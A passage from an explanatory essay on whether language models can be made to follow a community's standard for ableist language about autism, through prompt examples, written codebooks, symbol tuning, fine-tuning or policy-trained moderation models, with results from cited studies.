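The other result concerns posts containing reclaimed slurs for LGBTQ people. Each post had two harm labels, one assuming the writer was an insider and the other an outsider. The researchers used only one set of labels in each prompt, without explaining which. Models followed the outsider labels noticeably better, even though the more capable ones learned to accept the insider labels and improved with more examples. That improvement is encouraging for a term like "aspie", but Chochlakis and colleagues urge great caution in sensitive settings.

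### Applying both explanations to "deficit"

Nobody has published a label-in-a-haystack test on autism. In such a test, a prompt might contain a sentence that calls autism a deficit, labelled "ableist", and a model asked about the same sentence might answer "not ableist". The model could have failed to use the label, or it could have used its training to reach an answer consistent with the view of Singer and colleagues, who defend clinical vocabulary as accurate.

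Human raters could not settle this the way they did for the tweets, because their judgments would depend on which side of the dispute they took.

Chochlakis and colleagues call a label reasonable if someone who would choose differently can still accept the reasoning behind it as valid. Many defenders of clinical language could follow the argument that "deficit" demeans autistic people without being persuaded by it, and many critics could follow the argument that clinical language is precise. By this standard, both labels are reasonable for many of the disputed sentences, and a model should copy whichever one the prompt supplies. Failing to copy "ableist" would then be an error, even if the model's own answer was defensible.

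The existing autism results do not look much like principled disagreement. A model that applied a clinician's view of ableism should flag relatively few sentences. In their 2026 study, Rizvi and colleagues report an average recall of 0.53 and precision of 0.17 across all models and prompts, which implies that the models flagged about three times as many sentences as people did. The models' explanations also included medical language whichever label they gave, so it was not a consistent reason for calling a sentence harmless. In the AUTALIC experiment, Rizvi and colleagues found that scores changed with the wording of the question, which should have less effect on a model applying a settled view.

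The models are still somewhat consistent in accepting "deficit" and flagging "aspie". A reader who judged words by their formality would do the same, because "deficit" sounds professional and "aspie" sounds like slang. The models may have learned something like this from their training data, though that is a guess. It would be a real prior association, but not a considered position on clinical language.

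### Evidence that would separate failure from disagreement

Before a model labels anything, a researcher could ask it to state the rule that the examples follow. If it replied that the annotators object to descriptions of autism as a deficit, and then accepted a new "deficit" sentence, it must have found the rule but failed to apply it.

In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues similarly report that DeepSeek and Mistral had a solid conceptual understanding of autistic perspectives but failed to apply it consistently. They seem to have inferred this from agreement scores under different prompts, not from asking the models for a rule.

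A model's failure to state a rule would be harder to interpret, because a model can evidently use a rule without being able to describe it. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave models strings of words labelled according to simple rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". For the three rules that each model applied best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72% of the time. After further training, GPT-3 classified texts by ten such rules with over 90% accuracy but could not state any of them. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

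Asking a model for reasons is less useful than asking it for the rule. In their study of step-by-step reasoning, Chochlakis and colleagues had experts rate models' reasoning about emotions and morality. The experts considered 95% of GPT-4o mini's reasoning about emotions reasonable. When the examples in the prompt contained random labels and unrelated reasoning, the figure was still 89%. A thoughtful defence of "deficit" would therefore not show that the model had considered the labels in its prompt.

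A researcher could test whether a model disagrees with the annotators or has failed to apply their examples by asking it how these annotators would label each sentence, and then whether the sentence is ableist. Suppose the annotators had labelled a sentence ableist. If the model answered "ableist" to the first question and "not ableist" to the second, it could apply their standard even though its own answer differed, and a forum could use just the first question. If it answered "not ableist" to both, it would have failed to apply the examples, even if its answer to the second question was defensible.

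This distinction was unclear in the published prompts. The 2026 prompt introduced the examples as sentences with their "desired labels", which suggests that the model should comply, but the instruction that followed was to judge the sentence.

A haystack test would be a useful control. The researcher could supply each "deficit" sentence once with the label "ableist" and once with "not ableist", then do the same with sentences that nobody disputes.

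| What the model copies | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both labels, on every kind of sentence | It can follow labels in the prompt, so any earlier failure was one of generalising |
| Only "not ableist" on "deficit" sentences, but both labels on others | A prior association about clinical language outweighs the label |
| Only the more plausible label on undisputed sentences, and both on "deficit" sentences | It rejects clear mistakes and accepts either side of the dispute |
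| Neither label reliably | It is not using the labels, or they are missing from the prompt |

Replacing the labels "ableist" and "not ableist" with "K" and "M" would further narrow down the cause. If a model copied "K" for a "deficit" sentence but did not copy "ableist", that would show that it can use the example and that the meaning of "ableist" is the obstacle.

This test would also avoid the doubt about whether the 58 examples fitted into the context window, because a prompt with five examples is short and the researcher can put the labelled sentence directly before the question. The less capable models in the emotion study copied even random labels fairly readily, so models of the size used in *Beyond Keywords* would probably copy "ableist" too. If they failed to copy it only for "deficit" and "illness", that would be far stronger evidence of a prior association that examples cannot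 override than anything published so far.

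## Written definitions and further training compared with examples

If examples don't change how a model judges "deficit" language, a forum can write its standard as a rule or train the model further. In Rizvi and colleagues' 2026 study, a few lines of guidance worked better than 283 examples, but it is unclear whether the models followed it. Political scientists have tested this more directly.

### Definitions that contradict the name of a label

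Researchers who classify large numbers of texts usually write a codebook, which defines each category and explains how to handle difficult cases. The definitions often differ from ordinary usage or between codebooks. For example, one American project counts a rally in support of a politician as a protest, while another coding scheme does not. A model that applies the meaning of "protest" it learned in training will mislabel such rallies under one of the two schemes. Similarly, a model that applies its learned meaning of "ableist" will label some texts differently from some annotators.

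Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, put whole codebooks into the prompts of small open models. The models classified summaries of political violence in Pakistan (12 categories), news reports of American protests (8) and sentences from party manifestos (142). After preliminary tests on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, they continued with Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives weighted F1, with Llama's score before Mistral's. The last column shows the effect of further training.

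| Texts | Always choosing the most common category | Codebook in the prompt | Codebook and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 0.16 | 0.57, 0.53 | 0.81, 0.82 |
| American protests | 0.51 | 0.61, 0.65 | 0.68, 0.72 |
| Party manifestos | 0.03 | 0.19, 0.15 | not available, 0.38 |

Halterman and Keith ran three further tests of whether the models used the definitions at all. In the first, they replaced the category names with placeholders such as "LABEL_1". In the second, they swapped the real names so that each stood beside another category's definition. Both changes lowered the models' scores. In the third, they added a rule that a category did not apply to any document mentioning an elephant, and added a remark about elephants to some documents. Both models did poorly on this test, which a model passed only if it gave the right answer with and without the rule, and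 with and without the elephant.

Mistral's mistakes resemble those in the autism studies. It applied a label for support of the welfare state to a sentence about education funding, although the codebook excluded education from that category. It also labelled a report "rally", a word that appeared in the first sentence, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration.

One result suggests that definitions can do harm. When Halterman and Keith cut the codebook on Pakistan down to names and definitions, Mistral's F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.20. When they removed the definitions as well, it rose to 0.29. I would treat this result with caution, because both shortened versions lacked a reminder to answer only with a label. Removing that reminder alone lowered F1 by 0.11, so some of the wrong answers may have been badly formatted.

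He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, repeated several of these tests with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, which are closely related to the models in *Beyond Keywords*. The models had to classify what one political actor did to another, using 15 categories with fine distinctions between them. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding it counts as a protest, and ending it after negotiations counts as yielding.

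| Material in the prompt | Macro-F1 with normal names | Weighted F1 with placeholders | Weighted F1 with swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.457 | not tested | not tested |
| Labelled examples | 0.490 | 0.152 | 0.064 |
| Short definitions | 0.574 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Definitions, examples and rules for hard cases | 0.633 | 0.519 | 0.081 |

The columns use different measures and different numbers of texts, so only large differences between them are informative. With normal names, short definitions helped more than labelled examples, and the fullest codebook helped most. With placeholders, the definitions still worked fairly well, so the models evidently used them. With swapped names, scores fell to about the level of guessing among 15 categories.

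Text-curie-001 had also learned arbitrary labels from examples but not reversed ones. Models seem to have the most trouble when a label already means something else, whether they learn from definitions or from examples. But contradictory guidance in the prompts may explain part of the failure with swapped names. He and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts still used the original names in the instruction and in some definitions.

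If the pattern holds for autism, a forum might do better to avoid the word "ableist" in its prompt. It could instead define "rule 4" as a ban on describing autism as a deficit or illness, and ask the model whether a post breaks it. The model would then have no familiar meaning of "ableist" to rely on. Nobody has tested this, though a test would take an afternoon.

Written rules also have a weakness, because their order can affect a model's answers. When He and colleagues reversed the entries in the fullest codebook, 21.2% of the models' answers changed, although accuracy hardly moved (0.619 before and 0.625 after). Average accuracy doesn't show this instability, but a forum's members would notice it, because what happens to a post could depend on where its rule came in the list.

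### Training on labels that mean nothing

Further training can also make a model rely more on its prompt. Jerry Wei, who had led the 2023 study of reversed labels, then tried this with a method called symbol tuning. *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) started from Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned model that had failed to follow reversed labels at any size.

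The researchers built training prompts from 22 public datasets. Each prompt contained 2 to 10 examples per category and no instructions. They replaced the real labels with symbols drawn from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters, so a film review might have the label "foo" in one prompt and "2187" in another. Since the labels didn't reveal the task either, a model could reduce its errors only by working out from the examples which kind of text went with each symbol.

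No training prompt contained reversed labels. Yet when Wei and colleagues reversed the labels on datasets that the models had not trained on, the models followed the reversed labels more often than before the further training. The increase was 26.5 percentage points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 points for the one with 62 billion and 34.0 points for the one with 540 billion.

These are large gains from a low starting point. Symbol tuning brought the models back to roughly the level of the original PaLM. Their average score was still close to 50%, so by the earlier formula they followed the reversal on about half the texts. On three datasets, they did much better than chance. The prompts contained only four examples per label, and the models might have followed the reversal more often with more examples.

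The further training also lowered the smallest model's accuracy with ordinary labels and instructions, from 63.9% to 57.6% across 11 tasks, while the larger models improved slightly. Wei and colleagues suspect that the small model had partly lost its prior knowledge. Mixing in ordinary instruction data might prevent this, but the models followed reversed labels less well when the mixture contained less symbol data. This trade-off is awkward for a forum moderation tool built on a small model, because most posts need ordinary judgement and only a few require the model to override its prior associations.

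### Training on a few dozen examples

Symbol tuning prepares a model for any task. A forum with one task could instead train a model on its own labelled posts, and it may need fewer than expected. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* compared three ways of using the same examples with Gemma 2 models.

- Examples alone: the examples go into the prompt and the weights stay the same.
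- Fine-tuning alone: the model trains on each text and its label, and later receives new texts without examples.
- Both: the model trains on prompts that already contain other examples, and it receives examples again when it has to judge a new text.

The table shows average accuracy on 23 difficult reasoning tasks. Most tasks had 150 examples available in the larger condition.

| Model size and number of examples | Examples alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
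|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 30 examples | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 billion, about 150 | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| 9 billion, 30 examples | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| 9 billion, about 150 | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| 27 billion, 30 examples | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| 27 billion, about 150 | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

More examples did not help the models that only saw them in the prompt, but they helped considerably when the models trained on them. With both methods, the 9-billion-parameter model did better than a model three times its size given examples alone.

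On the reversed puzzle about returning to the starting point, the models did very badly with examples alone, much better with fine-tuning, and best with both. Adding a sentence to the prompt explaining that all the answers were reversed improved the results further. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, similar sentences lost their benefit as prompts grew longer. The results may differ because the models here had been trained with the sentence in the prompt and had learned what it required.

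The comparison also included a dataset of hate speech against immigrants and women, with at most 100 labelled texts. The 9-billion-parameter model had to label each text before training on it. It labelled 76.1% correctly with both methods together and 65.4% with fine-tuning alone.

Rizvi and colleagues had more labelled sentences than this, in files of about 284. Small models apparently could not use these files well as examples, but the files might have been large enough to train those models. Training would not have required much equipment, because adjusting only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, did about as well as adjusting all the weights (67.6% against 68.8% for the 9-billion-parameter model with 30 examples).

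The autism labels are less consistent than those in a reversed puzzle. Only a minority of the sentences were flagged, so a model might learn from 284 of them to flag fewer sentences overall, without learning anything about the word "deficit".

### Training on a community's own labels

A model can train on thousands of judgements from the people a text is about. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected 40,000 labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and LGBTQ people but not disabled people. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated how toxic each post was. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, more often because outsiders found a post toxic and members did not.

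The researchers then trained Llama-3.1 8B on about 6,150 posts, using different people's labels, and tested it on 669 others. They always scored it against the judgement of the group's own members.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Members' and outsiders' combined | 74.9% |
| Members' only | 75.2% |

The trained model beat OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 69.7% without training on these labels. The figures only weakly support Suvarna and colleagues' conclusion that members' labels are a better guide than outsiders'. Outsiders' labels produced 8.0 of the 10.9 points gained, so most of the benefit came from training on anyone's labels for posts of this kind. Members' labels added 2.9 points, or about 19 of 669 posts, and beat the combined labels by two posts.

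About 40% of the posts counted as toxic, so a model that flagged nothing would have been right about 60% of the time. The untrained model's 64.3% was therefore poor and the improvement substantial, but the trained model still got a quarter of the posts wrong. The results also don't separate out the posts on which members contradicted the untrained model, which a test of override would need. The same is true of BERT's higher score after fine-tuning on AUTALIC.

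Some of the improvement carried over to three other collections of toxic or hateful posts, where the average F1 rose from 64.7 to 68.0. The gain was only 1.7 points on one of them, which tests whether a model follows Facebook's moderation rules. We would expect these results if the model had learned partly about toxicity in general and partly about its training posts, most of which came with surrounding comments that GPT-4o had written.

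### Models that read a policy

Companies and researchers have also built moderation models that take a written policy in the prompt, so a platform can change its rules without retraining the model. The results depend heavily on how the developers trained it.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared giving models a written policy with giving them earlier decisions as examples, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 posts chosen at random, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best selection of examples. Only 27 of those posts broke the rules, so a single extra wrong flag would account for the difference. But with examples, the commercial models took about three times as long and cost about three times as much, and the open models took more than six times as long.

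The kind of instruction mattered too. Models given only a list of labels and short descriptions flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules on what each label covered and its exceptions roughly halved the flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. A statement of the platform's principles helped less. The general briefing in the AUTALIC experiment was also mostly a statement of principles.

Bluesky's policy mainly covers content such as pornography, threats and self-harm, on which two annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.81). A model can do well on such rules without overriding its existing associations. The result for Llama Guard, which Meta trained specifically to detect unsafe content, is more relevant. Its F1 on the random posts was 0.14, against 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was based on, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. The written policy apparently could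 not change the standard Llama Guard had learned from training on one fixed set of categories.

Guardrails for images (models that check whether a picture is allowed) have a similar problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested them on pictures that are acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another, and found that the guardrails often recognised risky content but didn't reliably follow the changed policy. According to *LPG* (2026), letting a guardrail reason freely before it answers doesn't solve this, because the model tends to process the policy superficially and rely on what it learned about safety in training.

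A remedy that several developers have tried is to train on policies that contradict one another. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small moderation model whose training data paired similar content with different policies and therefore with different correct answers. An invented case shows the principle:

| Policy in the prompt | Post | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every description of autism as a deficit | "Autism is a deficit in social communication." | Flag |
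| Allow clinical descriptions and flag only insults | "Autism is a deficit in social communication." | Allow |

A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times and gets one of them wrong, however strongly it associates the post with one label. Over thousands of such pairs, it can reduce its errors only by using the policy. Symbol tuning works for the same reason, since a fixed association is useless when the label changes from prompt to prompt. *SingGuard* (2026) and *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describe similar training for models that process images.

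Training a model to follow written policies looks to me like the most promising approach for disputed words such as "deficit", because the model learns to set its own judgement aside when the policy requires it. But the policies must be very clear. CoPE's developers wanted people reading a policy independently to reach the same decisions. AUTALIC's instructions left so much open that annotators often disagreed, so no model could closely follow the annotators' standard from the same instructions.

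A forum would probably have to start with a narrower rule, such as one that bars posts from describing autism as a deficit or illness unless the writer is speaking about themselves. Its moderators could label 50 posts independently and rewrite the rule wherever they disagreed. It would also help if the model named the rule each post broke, as models have to do in the benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026). The moderators could then see whether the model had flagged a post about "aspies" under the rule on deficits or for some other reason.

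### Labels, computing time and new wording

The approaches differ in what a forum has to supply and in what happens when it changes its mind.

| Approach | What the forum supplies | Main cost | To change the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule, ordinary model | A clear rule and some posts to test it on | Slightly longer prompts | Edit the rule |
| Examples in the prompt | Dozens to hundreds of labelled posts | Much longer prompts for every post | Relabel the examples |
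| Training on the forum's labels | Dozens to thousands of labelled posts | Hours of computing, once | Relabel and train again |
| Model trained on conflicting policies | A clear rule and some posts to test it on | Training, which the developer pays for | Edit the rule |

A small organisation could do the kind of training Halterman and Keith did, which took between 1.5 and 18 hours on a single gaming graphics card. They used 4,710 to 20,978 labelled texts, but the models learned most of what they would learn from about the first tenth. Symbol tuning needs far more equipment. The smallest Flan-PaLM took about an hour on 64 of Google's specialised chips, and the largest took six hours on 512. A developer would have to do it, once for all users.

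For many forums, the time people spend labelling will be the larger burden. With three annotators per post, as AUTALIC had per sentence, 2,000 posts require 6,000 judgements, and many of the posts are upsetting to read. A written rule requires far fewer judgements, though a forum still has to label some posts to test the rule.

It is less clear which approach works best on new wording. Forum members who object to "deficit" presumably also object to someone calling autistic people "defective" or saying that their brains need fixing. A written rule can cover all of these in one sentence, but small models may match its key words and miss the rest, as Mistral did with "rally". A model trained on labelled posts may also learn the words in those posts instead of what the members object to. Suvarna and colleagues found gains on other collections, which suggests that some of what a model learns transfers,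 but those collections differed from the training data in many ways besides wording.

For a direct test, researchers could train a model on posts that call autism a "deficit" or "illness", or supply such posts as examples, and then test it on posts that use words it was not shown, such as "impairment", "defect" or "broken". They would also need harmless sentences with the same words, such as a complaint about a broken phone, to check that the model had not simply learned to flag a longer list of words. AUTALIC contains too few suitable sentences, so they would have to collect and label new ones.
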